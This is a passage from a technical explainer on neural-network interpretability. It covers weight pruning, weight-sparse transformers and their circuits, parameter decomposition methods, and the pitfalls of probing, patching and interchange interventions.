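where t is the token that actually comes next, and 1(j = t) is 1 if that token is j and 0 otherwise. With w and s equal to 1 and pⱼ equal to 0.2, removing the weight lowers the loss by 0.135 when j is wrong and raises it by 0.865 when j is right. The weight is therefore helpful if j comes next more than 13.5% of the time. Since "utions" never comes next, its weight can only do harm.

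### What remains after pruning

Sorting the weights from "IN" by effectiveness moves "utions" far down the list and puts "E" second, after "T". But large weights aren't always misleading. A feature for Chinese text has its largest weights to pieces of Chinese characters, and those weights are helpful. Sorting by effectiveness doesn't remove all the interference either. For a feature that responds mainly to the ends of French words, some harmful weights still rank among the most effective.

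A single weight can mislead even when interference isn't the cause. One feature responds to line breaks in code, but its weight from the line-break token is only weakly positive, and its largest positive weights come from positions in the text. Attention carries position information to the same feature with the opposite sign, so the two contributions nearly cancel. The feature depends on attention to bring in the information that the text is code, and strong negative weights from other whitespace tokens keep it off at those tokens.

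Across the whole model, the most effective weights were overwhelmingly helpful. When Turner and colleagues removed the least effective 70% of virtual weights, the loss rose by about 0.01 nats. Removing 85% raised it by less than 0.1 nats. For comparison, the model's loss was 3.38 nats, and guessing uniformly would give 8.32.

The remaining 15% is still about 50 million weights, many times the original 2.9 million parameters. Pruning down to roughly the original number seriously damaged the model. In a random sample of 7,765 virtual weights, 47.6% had positive average helpfulness, so a better measure of importance probably wouldn't help much. But many of these effects were tiny, and keeping 90% of the total helpfulness in the sample would take only 2.4% of the weights, or about 8 million. Keeping 99% would take 13.6%. These estimates assume that the effects of removing weights add up, which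 they may not.

Turner and colleagues think the problem is the choice of units. If tokens that end a word promote tokens that start one, that single rule appears as millions of helpful weights between individual tokens. Units such as parts of speech might need far fewer weights. Even in this tiny model, though, measuring helpfulness for every weight required too much computation. This is because a typical weight helps on some tokens and hurts on others, so its average effect only becomes clear over a huge amount of text.

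### Training a model with mostly zero weights

Preventing interference by allowing a model only a few connections is easier than removing it afterward. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained transformers on Python code, forcing almost all the weights to zero. After each training step, they kept the largest entries of every weight matrix and set the rest to zero. The share they kept fell gradually from 100% to about 0.1% in the sparsest models. They also kept only the largest quarter of the activations at each point where a component reads, writes or computes.

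Spreading a concept over many numbers in the residual stream takes many weights, so this training discourages it. The training also gives the individual numbers, or channels, a meaning they lack in ordinary models. Researchers can rotate an ordinary model's residual stream freely, but in a sparse model most rotations would turn zeros into nonzero weights and exceed the limit on them. In the post *The difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity*, Gao calls the method a straightforward way to guarantee sparse interactions without interference weights.

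To find circuits, Gao and colleagues wrote 20 simple tasks in which the model has to choose between two completions. They defined a node as a single neuron, a single number in a query, key or value, or a place where a component reads or writes one residual channel. An edge is a nonzero weight between two nodes. For each task, they trained a switch for every node to minimize

task loss + c × number of nodes left on

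where c sets the penalty for each node. A node that is off keeps its average activation. A switch that is simply on or off has no useful gradient, so training uses the gradient of a smooth curve in its place. The standard target was a task loss of 0.15, which corresponds to a typical probability of about 86% for the correct token.

### A circuit that closes a string

In Python, a string that opens with a double quote must close with one, and the same goes for single quotes. One circuit does this almost perfectly with 12 nodes and nine edges:

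1. In the first MLP layer, one neuron responds to an opening double quote and another to an opening single quote.
2. The neurons write to two residual channels. One channel is positive for either quote, and the other is positive for a double quote and negative for a single one.
3. In a later layer, an attention head uses the "either quote" channel as its key and the "which quote" channel as its value. The query at the last token is always positive, so the head attends to the opening quote and copies its type.
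4. A positive result promotes a closing double quote, and a negative result promotes a single one.

Suppose the string opens with a single quote, and both channels have size 1 there. The key is then 1 at the quote and 0 elsewhere, and the value at the quote is −1. If the query is large, almost all the attention goes to the quote, and the head writes about −1 at the last token.

The two neurons and the head's key and value numbers have only 41 edges to the rest of the network, including the nine in the circuit. Gao and colleagues are therefore optimistic that someone could find the circuit without knowing the task in advance. This would be much harder for a circuit that decides whether to close a list with one bracket or two, because its six main channels have 283 edges.

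That bracket circuit could still be tested by using it to predict the model's mistakes. The circuit estimates nesting depth by averaging an "open bracket" signal over all the earlier tokens. This average shrinks as a list gets longer, so the model should mistake long nested lists for flat ones, and it did, even without pruning. Also as predicted, an extra open bracket in an earlier comment made the model close a flat list with two brackets.

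### Smaller circuits and what they cost

Averaged over the tasks, circuits in a sparse model were about 16 times smaller than those in a dense model with the same loss on the training distribution. A dense model is an ordinary one, in which nearly all weights are nonzero. Making a model of fixed size sparser shrank its circuits but worsened its predictions. Adding possible connections while keeping the number of nonzero weights fixed led to both smaller circuits and better predictions.

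A sparse model needs 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as a dense model of similar ability. Graphics chips are fastest when they multiply solid blocks of numbers, and zeros scattered through a matrix waste most of that work, according to an appendix to *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*. Nvidia's H100 can do about 989 trillion operations per second on dense blocks, but only about 60 trillion on its more flexible circuits. Gao and colleagues expect that sparse models of this kind will never be as efficient as dense ones.

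They also could not keep models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. Barez and colleagues still listed this as a difficulty in November 2026. Even in small models, some concepts are spread over several nodes that also do other things.

Pruned circuits may also misrepresent how the full model works. In *Weight-sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, Drori (2026) trained similar models on simple stories and again found smaller circuits in most of the sparse models. But pruning also found a circuit for a nonsense task, predicting "is" after a male name and "when" after a female one. This circuit was over 95% accurate with about 30 nodes, while the real task of choosing "he" or "she" took about 10. In one circuit for the real task, an attention head spread its attention evenly over the text, but in the full model the same head attended strongly to the name.

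On another task, pruning often found a circuit that failed when two names in a sentence had the same gender. The full model handled those sentences correctly 81% of the time, so it must have used a different method. Drori blames the pruning, not the sparse training. Drori also set removed nodes to zero, while Gao and colleagues set them to their average values. Using zero gave smaller circuits but may have made them less faithful to the full model. A small circuit that performs well is weak evidence of how the full model works. The bracket circuit has better support because it predicted new errors in the full model.

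### Describing one weight in a sentence

Pruning shows what a weight does in one task, but the weight may do something else in other text. *The parameters in weight-sparse transformers are interpretable* (2026) tests whether a short description can cover all the text where a weight matters.

The method removes one weight and finds the places in a large body of text where the model's predictions change most. A language model looks at these places and proposes up to 100 short rules, each with a description and a small program that checks the nearby tokens. One rule might be "the current token is 'import' or 'from'". The researchers then remove the weight everywhere except where the rule applies, and calculate

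recovery = 1 − (L_rule − L_full) / (L_removed − L_full)

L_full is the loss of the intact model, L_removed is the loss without the weight, and L_rule is the loss when the weight is present only where the rule applies. If these are 2.000, 2.010 and 2.001, the rule recovers 90% of the weight's effect.

A weight counts as interpretable if its best rule recovers at least 75% of the effect, the places outside the rule account for at most 25% of the effect, and the rule applies to no more than half the text. A rule that chose 40% of places at random would recover only about 40% of the effect, so it would fail.

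On new text, 17–35% of the nonzero weights in two sparse models passed, compared with 5–9% in two dense models. Excluding weights that pass only on a lucky sample of text leaves 12–31% for the sparse models and almost none for the dense ones. The percentages vary by up to about 30 percentage points depending on which language model writes the rules, but the sparse models had higher percentages than the dense ones with all four that the researchers tried.

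"Interpretable" here means that a rule identifies when a weight matters, not what it computes. The rules use only tokens up to eight places away. For one weight in the quote-closing circuit, the best rule based on the current token alone failed completely, because the same quotation mark can open or close a string. A rule that could use earlier tokens passed easily. Some of the weights that failed may therefore have a simple role that depends on meaning or on more distant text.

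The test can also reveal more than a neuron's activations do. One neuron in Gao and colleagues' model responds to numbers in general, but it has separate input weights for one-, two- and three-digit numbers.

### From sparse models to dense ones

People mostly use dense models, so sparse circuits are more useful if dense models contain something similar. Gao and colleagues found that the tokens a sparse model predicts poorly are largely the same ones a dense model predicts poorly. The correlation is about as strong as the one between two dense models with different random starting points. This is weak evidence of shared mechanisms, since some tokens are hard to predict by any method.

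A more direct approach is to connect a sparse model to a dense one. OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025) describes extracting sparse circuits from existing dense models as one way to avoid the compute that sparse training requires. In early experiments, Gao and colleagues trained a sparse model together with "bridges", which translate between its activations and those of a dense model before every attention and MLP layer. Training rewards accurate translation, and also good predictions when the computation starts in one model and finishes in the other.

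They then changed the "which quote" channel in a four-layer sparse model from double to single and translated the change into the dense model. The dense model's probability of closing with a single quote rose steeply. A similar edit to a channel for lines that should end in a colon had a weaker effect.

These edits suggest that the two models hold corresponding information at the same layer. They don't show that the dense weights compute it in the same way, because a sparse model can learn to produce matching activations through a different computation. The experiments also covered only two tasks.

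Other researchers sparsify part of a dense model's computation. In *Sparse Attention Post-Training for Mechanistic Interpretability*, Draye, Lei and colleagues (2025) trained existing models further, penalizing each connection attention makes between two tokens. OLMo-7B kept 0.44% of these connections, while its loss rose from 2.24 to 2.29. Circuits in the sparsified models needed up to four times fewer heads and up to 100 times fewer edges. Performance drops far less than with sparse weights, but the weight matrices stay dense, and the additional training may replace the original model's mechanisms with simpler ones.

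*Sparsely connected cross-layer transcoders*, a post by Drori, instead leaves the model unchanged and trains transcoders in which each feature depends on only a few earlier ones. This targets interference weights directly, though the results are preliminary.

Dense models may also need less untangling than the comparison of circuit sizes suggests. Besides the hundred or so neurons that control subject-verb agreement, Arora and colleagues found small groups of neurons in a dense model that perform separate steps in answering a question about a state capital, such as going from a city to its state. Steering those groups changed the model's answer. But these circuits consist of whole neurons, and each neuron still has thousands of nonzero weights.

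## Splitting weight matrices into working parts

A step in a network's computation may not correspond to a single neuron or weight. Parameter decomposition splits the weight matrices of a trained model into simpler, learned matrices that add up to the originals. Each simpler matrix is meant to do one job. Unlike weight-sparse training, this method leaves the model unchanged.

### Singular value decomposition

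The standard way to split a matrix is singular value decomposition, or SVD, which writes any matrix as a sum:

W = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

Each term is a rank-one matrix that reads along v and writes along u, with strength σ. The v's are all at right angles to each other, and so are the u's. The terms are ordered from strongest to weakest, and the sum of the first k is the best possible approximation of W with k terms.

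The right angles limit the number of terms. A matrix with two rows has at most two, however many features it handles. Consider again the three features at 120 degrees. The matrix that stores them has one column per feature: (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87). One SVD of this matrix has these two terms:

- The first reads feature 1 minus half of features 2 and 3, and writes along the first axis.
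- The second reads feature 2 minus feature 3, and writes along the second axis.

If only feature 2 is active, both terms contribute, so removing either one makes the output wrong. The two terms also have equal singular values, so rotating them gives other, equally valid SVDs.

Splitting the matrix into its three columns is more useful, because an input with one active feature then needs only one part. *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues, 2025) points out that SVD cannot produce such a split. For example, in a toy network with five features in two dimensions, SVD gives at most two parts. SVD also depends only on the matrix, not on which inputs occur or how later layers use the output.

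### What the parts should satisfy

Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, set four aims for a decomposition:

1. The parts add up to the original weights.
2. Each input needs as few parts as possible.
3. Removing the parts that an input doesn't need, wholly or partly and in any combination, leaves the output unchanged.
4. Each part is as simple as possible.

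The third aim rules out sets of parts that are only lookup tables. Suppose we invent a separate part for every training text, built to give the right output on that text, and call it the only part the text needs. We then add one last part so that the total matches the original weights. These parts meet the first two aims, but we learn nothing about the network from them. They fail the third aim because keeping some of the other texts' parts switched on would ruin the output.

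The third aim also matters for combining explanations. If it is met, the parts needed for one text, combined with the parts needed for another, should still give the right output on both.

### From attributions to random masks

The first method, attribution-based parameter decomposition, gives every part its own value for every weight in the network. For each input, it uses gradients to estimate how much each part affects the output. It then adds up the k parts with the largest estimates and trains this sum to reproduce the original output. In the five-feature network, Braun and colleagues recovered parts that pointed almost exactly along the five columns, though they were about 11% too short.

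With this method, 100 parts take as much memory as 100 copies of the network. Gradients are often poor estimates of what removing a part would do. Researchers also have to choose k in advance, and the method works only for a narrow range of values.

*Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey, 2025) addressed all three problems. Each part, called a subcomponent, is a rank-one piece of a single matrix and takes far less memory. Small trained networks predict how important each subcomponent is for a given input. During training, the method shrinks the less important ones by random amounts and checks that the output stays the same. In the five-feature network, the lengths of the recovered parts were within 1% of the correct values.

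The two methods gave different results on the network with 50 neurons and 100 functions. Both split its input matrix into 100 parts, one per function. The attribution-based method also split the output matrix into 100 parts, while the stochastic method found 50 subcomponents there that seemed to act as a single part. Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey blame a badly chosen k for the earlier, attribution-based result. But they did not know which answer to expect, so this matrix is a weaker test than the five-feature network.

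### Adversarial decomposition step by step

The 2026 method, adversarial parameter decomposition, is the first to split up a whole language model. It writes each weight matrix as a sum of subcomponents and a remainder Δ:

W = u₁v₁ᵀ + u₂v₂ᵀ + … + Δ

Each subcomponent has a read direction v and a write direction u. A matrix can have more subcomponents than rows or columns, so the subcomponents can handle features in superposition.

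A separate transformer takes the model's activations and predicts an importance g between 0 and 1 for every subcomponent at every token. In the main experiment, this predictor has eight layers, a width of 2,048 and more than 500 million parameters, about eight times as many as the model it helps to explain.

Each subcomponent is then multiplied by a mask:

m = g + (1 − g)r

where r is between 0 and 1. If g is 1, the mask is always 1 and the subcomponent stays intact. If g is 0, the mask can take any value from 0 to 1. With g = 0.2 and r = 0.5, it is 0.6. The remainder always has an importance of 0. The model runs with the masked matrices, and training compares its output with the original output.

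Testing every combination of masks is impossible, so the method draws some values of r at random and finds others by gradient ascent, which adjusts r to make the output as wrong as possible. Testing only random masks can miss serious problems. Suppose 100 supposedly unimportant subcomponents each contribute to some output, 50 of them +0.1 and 50 of them −0.1. With random masks, the contributions mostly cancel and the total is typically about 0.3. An adversarial search can remove all the negative contributions and keep the positive ones, for a total of 5.

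The training loss has five terms:

1. the difference from the original output under adversarial masks;
2. the same difference under random masks;
3. the sum of gᵖ over all subcomponents, which pushes importances toward zero;
4. a penalty on subcomponents that are important too often;
5. the squared size of the remainder.

In the third term, p falls from 2 to 0.4 during training, so the term depends more on how many importances are above zero and less on their size.

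The fourth term discourages one rank-one matrix from doing two unrelated jobs on different texts. Splitting such a matrix in two wouldn't reduce the third term, since one of the halves would be important wherever the whole was. The fourth term multiplies each gᵖ by log₂(1 + s), where s is the sum of gᵖ for that subcomponent over the whole batch of text. A subcomponent with an importance of 1 at eight positions contributes 8 × log₂ 9, or about 25. Splitting it into two subcomponents with four positions each reduces the total to about 19.

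### How well the subcomponents reproduce the model

Bushnaq and colleagues decomposed a four-layer transformer with 67 million parameters, trained on the Pile, a large collection of text and code. They split its 24 attention and MLP matrices, but not its embeddings, into 38,912 subcomponents. Only 9,972 subcomponents remained in use after training, and on average 205 had an importance above zero at a given position.

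Without the remainder, the decomposed model performed as follows:

| Version | Loss | Pretraining compute recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.71 | 100% |
| All subcomponents | 2.72 | 82.4% |
| Random masks | 2.84 | 26.9% |
| Only subcomponents with importance above 0 | 2.94 | 11.8% |
| Only subcomponents with importance above 0.5 | 3.02 | 8.0% |

The last column gives the share of training compute after which the original model had the same loss. Using only the subcomponents with an importance above zero gives about the same loss as stopping training after 12% of the compute. Much of what the model learned late in training is missing, even though the losses look close. Replacing one layer of GPT-4 with a sparse autoencoder gave a loss equivalent to 10% of its training compute, though figures for such different models are hard to compare.

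Adversarial masks do much more damage. The Kullback–Leibler divergence from the original output was 0.83 after 20 steps of gradient ascent, 3.8 after 80, 25 after 160 and 40 after 320. Giving every token in the vocabulary the same probability would produce a divergence of at most 11, so the masks from 160 and 320 steps make the model far worse than a uniform guess. These masks change only subcomponents that are predicted to be less than fully important.

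Some of this failure may be unavoidable. Features in superposition cause small errors that normally cancel, and a strong enough search can always find masks that make these errors add up. In their tests, Bushnaq and colleagues make the search use the same values of r for all the texts in a batch, so that it can't exploit accidental errors on a single text. They think a decomposition could be much more robust than theirs, but they don't know how much robustness is enough.

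One motive for decomposing weights is to separate useful connections from interference, but Shi and colleagues note that nobody has tested whether it does so on a network in which both are known. They add that Olah and colleagues question an assumption behind all these methods, that mechanisms simply add up in the weights.

### The comparison with transcoders

Bushnaq and colleagues also replaced all four MLP layers with transcoders. For a given number of active parts, the subcomponents raised the loss less than the transcoders did. This held for three ways of counting parts. The counting method matters because a transcoder latent and a subcomponent contain different numbers of parameters.

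But the comparison gave the subcomponents an advantage, because their training rewards a correct final output, while transcoders normally learn to imitate each layer separately. When the researchers trained transcoders on the final output too, the best ones outperformed the subcomponents under the conditions they were trained for. For example, one set of transcoders raised the loss by 0.23, compared with 0.42 for the subcomponents.

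Those transcoders were trained with each layer receiving the original model's activations. When each layer instead received the output of the transcoders before it, errors built up and the loss rose by about 3. Transcoders trained on the output of earlier transcoders failed badly when given the original activations. The subcomponents raised the loss by 0.32 to 0.42 in both settings. The transcoders had apparently learned to compensate for particular errors, so a low loss in one setting is weak evidence that they compute what the original layers do.

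The number of subcomponents in use also stayed between 6,500 and 7,000 as the number available varied from half to four times that in the main experiment. Transcoders, by contrast, used more latents as their dictionaries grew, often by splitting one latent into several. The steady count is good evidence that the method doesn't keep producing narrower parts when more subcomponents are available.

The subcomponents themselves vary between runs, even though their number is stable. Across runs with different random starting points, the best-matching write directions had an average cosine similarity of only 0.48 and the read directions 0.52, compared with 0.81 for ordinary per-layer transcoders. Bushnaq and colleagues suggest that a network may have many equally good decompositions. If so, a single subcomponent is less well defined than a neuron, which is the same in every analysis of a given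 model.

### How the model predicts "her"

After "The princess lost", the model gives "her" a probability of 0.586. To find out why, the researchers froze the subcomponents and recalculated their importances for this one prediction, again using random and adversarial masks. This left 150 subcomponents. They then used gradients to estimate how strongly each directly affected the others.

The two strongest effects on "her" came from separate paths:

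1. At "princess", two subcomponents in the first layer's MLP respond to the word. The second of them is also active on female names and other text about women, as well as in some unrelated contexts. In the fourth layer, an attention value subcomponent reads what they wrote, and attention carries it to "lost". An output subcomponent there promotes "her".
2. At "lost", subcomponents in the first layer's MLP respond to verbs. They activate a verb subcomponent in the third layer's MLP, which in turn activates one that promotes pronouns.

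In the first path, the attention's key subcomponent is active on almost every token, so the attention is not specific to princesses or pronouns. The subcomponent seems to be part of a general tendency to attend to the previous token. Removing the output subcomponent from the full model changed its top prediction to "his", which supports this account of the first path.

For "The prince lost", the model predicts "his", and 95 of the 150 subcomponents appear again at the same positions. The subcomponents that carry information from "prince" are less specific to gender. They respond in both male and female contexts, but more often in male ones. When the researchers ran the princess sentence with only the six main subcomponents from the prince sentence, the model predicted "his". They suggest that "his" is the default unless something in the text favors "her", but two sentences are not much evidence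 for this.

The same example shows that a small circuit can be misleading. Without random or adversarial masks, only six subcomponents remained for the princess sentence, almost exactly the ones in the two paths. Alone, they gave "her" a probability of 0.895, above the full model's 0.586. But when adversarial masks partly restored the other subcomponents, the probability fell below 0.0005, because the six can't offset the parts of the network that favor other words. Even the circuit of 150 is incomplete, since adversarial masks lowered its probability for "her" to 0.443.

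### Attention spread over several heads

Each attention layer in this model has six heads, and their query matrices are stacked into one large matrix. A query subcomponent therefore has a single read direction v, but its write direction has a separate section u for each head. Key subcomponents have the same form. The score of head h is a sum over all pairs of a query subcomponent Q and a key subcomponent K:

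score = Σ (v_Q · xᵢ) (u_Qʰ · R u_Kʰ) (v_K · xⱼ)

Here xᵢ and xⱼ are the vectors at the two positions, and R is the rotation for the distance between them. The middle factor depends only on the weights and the distance, so researchers can calculate in advance how strongly two subcomponents interact in each head.

In the second layer, the largest query subcomponent and the largest key subcomponent are active on more than 96% of tokens. In several heads, they interact most strongly at short distances. When Bushnaq and colleagues removed query subcomponents one at a time, only removing the largest clearly reduced attention to recent tokens, and it did so in every head that had attended to them strongly. One head has the strongest effect, but the computation extends well beyond the single "previous token head" to which researchers would usually attribute this behavior.

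The same query subcomponent also interacts with a key subcomponent for punctuation, line breaks and common words such as "and". This pair directs attention to earlier boundaries in the text, at distances that vary by head. A head can therefore contribute to several behaviors, each of which may also involve other heads.

Other computations are more local. A query subcomponent for verbs such as "is" and "seems" interacts with a key subcomponent for "it", mainly in one head and more weakly in another. This interaction helps the model recognize phrases such as "it is", but sometimes links a verb to an unrelated "it" in an earlier sentence.

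What the heads copy is less clear. The heads that attend to recent tokens seem to read mostly different parts of the residual stream, which would let them together carry more information than one head could. But these parts overlapped about as much as they would for random matrices, so this is only weak evidence.

### Changing one write direction by hand

A subcomponent's read and write directions suggest a simple way to edit a model. Bushnaq and colleagues found a subcomponent in the third layer's MLP that responds to the first character of an emoticon, such as the colon in ":)", but hardly at all to colons elsewhere. They kept its read direction v and replaced its write direction u:

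W′ = W + (u_new − u)vᵀ

The new direction raises the score of the letter "o", and the edited model tended to complete emoticons as surprised faces, ":o". Like ROME's edits, this edit is a rank-one change to an MLP's second matrix, but its read direction came from the decomposition rather than from averaging activations for a chosen subject.

The researchers compared the manual edit with LoRA, which trains a small low-rank addition to a weight matrix. With ten training examples, LoRA caused less disturbance than the manual edit near emoticons but more in other text. With 947 examples, it did better in both places. The researchers chose emoticons because the model had a few subcomponents devoted to them. The experiment shows that the directions are accurate enough to make a predictable change, but ordinary training is the better editing method when there are enough examples.

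### Decomposing only what matters for one task

A full decomposition takes a lot of compute, and much of it may be irrelevant to a particular question. *Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks* (Vigouroux and Sharkey, 2026) splits only the weights that matter for chosen texts into subcomponents. On those texts, the subcomponents have to reproduce the model's output while adversarial masks act on the remaining weights. On ordinary text, the remaining weights stay fully switched on and handle everything else. Training also on ordinary text keeps the subcomponents from interfering there.

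After testing the method on toy networks and two short prompts, they applied it to CSS, a language for styling web pages, in the same four-layer model. This took about 7% of the compute of the full decomposition and produced 1,638 subcomponents. When the model used only these subcomponents, the divergence between its output and the original model's was about 0.6 on CSS and at least 2 on every other language tested.

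Another experiment tested a 12-layer model on two common lines of Python, "import numpy as np" and "import pandas as pd". Removing the subcomponents specific to each line stopped the model from completing that line and barely affected other text. Vigouroux and Sharkey also swapped the write directions within two pairs of subcomponents, which made the model complete "import numpy as" with "pd" and "import pandas as" with "np". On most other tokens, the divergence stayed below 0.1.

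This result is stronger evidence than a successful deletion, because training never rewarded such swaps and these were the only two pairs tried. But short memorized phrases are an easy case. If a network has redundant mechanisms for a task, the method might also find only some of them and leave the rest in the remainder.

### Tying weights to activation features

For larger models, Cao and colleagues train a sparse dictionary on the residual stream and pair each feature with one rank-one piece of a weight matrix. Each piece is switched on exactly when its feature is active, so the feature also helps describe what the piece does. Training compares the summed output of the active pieces with the output of the full matrix, rather than measuring their effect on the model's final output.

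They tested one matrix in each of three models, the largest being Qwen-3-8B. To measure how coherent the pieces were, they gave a language model four texts that activated a piece and one that didn't, and asked it to find the odd one out. In Gemma-2-2B, it succeeded 62% of the time for pieces from their method and 20% for pieces from adversarial decomposition, which is no better than chance. Adding the local training signal improved adversarial decomposition, but it still did worse than their method.

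Cao and colleagues also used the method to study a well-known circuit in GPT-2 small. The circuit completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to", where the next word should be "Mary". Earlier research had identified the heads involved. Cao and colleagues found pieces of those heads' weights that detect the repeated name, and showed how these pieces connect to a later head that suppresses that name.

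However, the method gives up some of the original aims. The pieces don't have to add up to the weights, and training doesn't check whether inactive pieces can be restored in any combination. Cao and colleagues tried adding both requirements and found mixed or harmful effects. Their pieces are easier to understand, and the method works in much larger models, but without those requirements the pieces can more easily reproduce a matrix's outputs in a way the model doesn't use.

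## How claims about implementation are tested

If researchers say that a direction encodes "is in French", they may mean only that they can read the language from it, or that the model relies on it to choose the next word. From weakest to strongest, the main claims are:

| Claim | Usual test |
|---|---|
| The feature can be read from the activations | A probe predicts it on new text |
| Changing the feature changes behavior | Ablation, steering or patching alters the output |
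| The network uses the feature as described | Changing the feature has the specific effects that the description predicts |
| The description covers the computation | The described parts give the right output on new inputs, and whatever happens to the other parts |

Shi and colleagues use a finer, six-level scale but warn that one level doesn't always imply another. For example, replacing an activation with a reconstruction can preserve the model's behavior even if the reconstruction doesn't reflect how the model computes. Ayonrinde and Jaburi likewise distinguish behavioral faithfulness, in which an explanation gives the same outputs as the model, from explanatory faithfulness, in which its intermediate steps also match the model's.

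To test whether a network uses a feature as described, researchers often use interchange interventions, which are activation patches with a predicted result. Suppose a network adds three numbers, and someone proposes that it adds the first two and stores their sum along one direction. If so, the stored value should be 3 for 1 + 2 + 3 and 9 for 4 + 5 + 6. Copying the activation along that direction from the run on 4 + 5 + 6 into the run on 1 + 2 + 3 should make the network answer 9 + 3 = 12. Interchange accuracy is the share of these interventions that give the predicted answer.

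Adversarial masks test the last claim in the table, that the description covers the computation.

### Features that a random network also has

A probe can succeed on a feature that the network never learned. Hänni and colleagues prove this for a layer of ReLU neurons with random input weights. To read the AND of "French" and "cooking", we add the activations of neurons whose weights for the two features have the same sign, and subtract those of neurons whose weights have opposite signs. If every weight is 1 or −1, there are four equally common kinds of neuron:

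| Features present | A: 1, 1 | B: 1, −1 | C: −1, 1 | D: −1, −1 | A − B − C + D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| French | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Cooking | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Both | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 |

Halving each value in the last column gives the AND. The proof uses normally distributed weights and allows other features to be present. The effects of these other features mostly cancel if the layer is wide enough and only a few of them are present.

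Nobody trained this layer to combine French with cooking, and no later layer needs the combination. Hänni and colleagues think this could explain why a 2024 study could probe language models for arbitrary XORs of features (an XOR is 1 when exactly one of two features is present). A sensible control is to train the same probe on an untrained copy of the network.

### Autoencoders that hardly leave their starting point

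Random baselines are also useful for testing sparse autoencoders. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) compared ordinary autoencoders with three restricted versions, mainly on a middle layer of Gemma-2-2B. One version had fixed random write directions, and another had fixed random read directions. The least restricted version could change its write directions, but each had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting value.

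The restricted autoencoders scored close to the ordinary ones on several standard tests: 0.87 against 0.90 on how well short descriptions predict when a latent is active, 0.69 against 0.72 on identifying a concept from a single latent, and 0.73 against 0.72 on editing one fact about a subject without changing others. A dictionary with 73,728 latents will probably contain some that match a given concept by chance, which can raise its score.

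However, the mildest restriction allows more learning than it seems to. A unit vector with a cosine similarity of 0.8 to its starting value can have a component of 0.6 along another direction, while random unit vectors in this model's 2,304 dimensions typically have components of about 0.02 along each other. The version with fixed write directions did clearly worse in some comparisons. In one, it explained 58% of the variance in the activations, compared with 79% for the mildest restriction and 85% for the ordinary autoencoder. Learning the directions therefore helps, and Korznikov and colleagues present their results as a criticism of the tests rather than of autoencoders in general.

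### A patch that opens an unused pathway

Interventions can mislead too. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) gives an example with one input x and three neurons, whose activations are A = x, B = 0 and C = x. The output is 2B + C, which equals x. A varies with the input but does not affect the output, and B would affect the output but never varies, so only C carries the input to the output.

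Now suppose we patch the direction halfway between A and B, (1, 1, 0), from a run with x = 5 into a run with x = 1. The activations differ by (4, 0, 4), and the part of this difference along (1, 1, 0) is (2, 2, 0). Adding it to (1, 0, 1) gives (3, 2, 1), so the output is 2 × 2 + 1 = 5, the same as in the run with x = 5. The patch produces this output because the variation in A makes it activate B, although normally neither A nor B contributes to the output.

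Makelov and colleagues found something similar in the GPT-2 circuit that predicts "Mary" after "John gave a drink to", which uses the order in which the two names first appeared. Gradient descent found a direction in one MLP layer that seemed to encode this order, and patching it removed 46.7% of the model's preference for the correct name. But patching the whole layer slightly increased that preference. At least three quarters of the dimensions of the neuron activations have no effect on the layer's output, so there are many directions like A. Keeping only the part of the direction that affects the output reduced the effect of the patch from 46.7% to 13.5%. For a direction in the residual stream, the same check reduced the effect only from 140.7% to 127.5%, and both patches reversed the average preference.

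In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) reject the word "illusion" and argue that neuron C would also fail the check. The part of C's direction that affects the output is (0, 0.4, 0.2), and patching with this vector gives an output of 1.8 instead of 5. Rescaling the vector to length 1 raises the output to 5, but the same check on (1, 1, 0) then also gives 5. The check therefore can't identify C as the right direction in this network. Makelov and colleagues acknowledge that the roles of the neurons in their example are somewhat artificial, because a rotation of the hidden space can exchange them.

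The reply by Wu and colleagues also questions the GPT-2 result, because the MLP direction changed the model's answer in only 4.2% of cases. They count this as a failure to find any structure. Makelov and colleagues answer that several components may contribute to the same task, so a partial effect can still matter. In a separate experiment on facts, Makelov and colleagues had fitted each direction to a single pair of facts. Wu and colleagues object that such a direction would probably not work for other facts, and recommend fitting on many examples and testing on new ones.

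Both groups expect these directions to be common in MLP layers. Patching along one of them shows what the layer can be made to do, which may be enough for steering, but not what the layer normally does. Patching the whole layer is a simple way to check.

### Many explanations for one network

More than one explanation may get a perfect score. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network to compute XOR. With two hidden layers of three neurons each, the network was small enough for them to test every possible circuit. Simpler logic gates can be combined to produce XOR in many ways, such as "at least one input is 1, but not both" or "one input is 1 and the other is 0, or the reverse".

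Researchers found 85 circuits that each computed XOR perfectly on their own. On average, each circuit had about 536 consistent interpretations as a set of logic gates. The researchers also started from two algorithms and looked for groups of neurons that matched the intermediate steps. Both algorithms reached perfect interchange accuracy, in a combined total of 159 different placements in the network. These explanations disagree about which steps the network performs or where it performs them, unlike harmless ambiguities such as a change of coordinates or the freedom to rescale queries and keys.

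The problem got worse in larger networks, where the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 with two neurons per hidden layer to 910,000 with five. The median fell as the network had to compute more gates at once, up to about four. XOR has only four possible inputs, apart from noise, so it rules out few explanations, and richer tasks may rule out more. But in a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits.

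If the map between a network and an algorithm can be any function, almost any algorithm can count as an explanation of the network. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) prove that such maps can match any network to any algorithm under fairly weak assumptions, mainly that different inputs produce different activations and that suitable activations can produce every output. Roughly, a flexible enough map can identify the input from the activation, compute the algorithm's intermediate value itself, and choose a new activation that produces the required answer. With such maps, even language models with random weights reached 100% interchange accuracy on the task with Mary and John.

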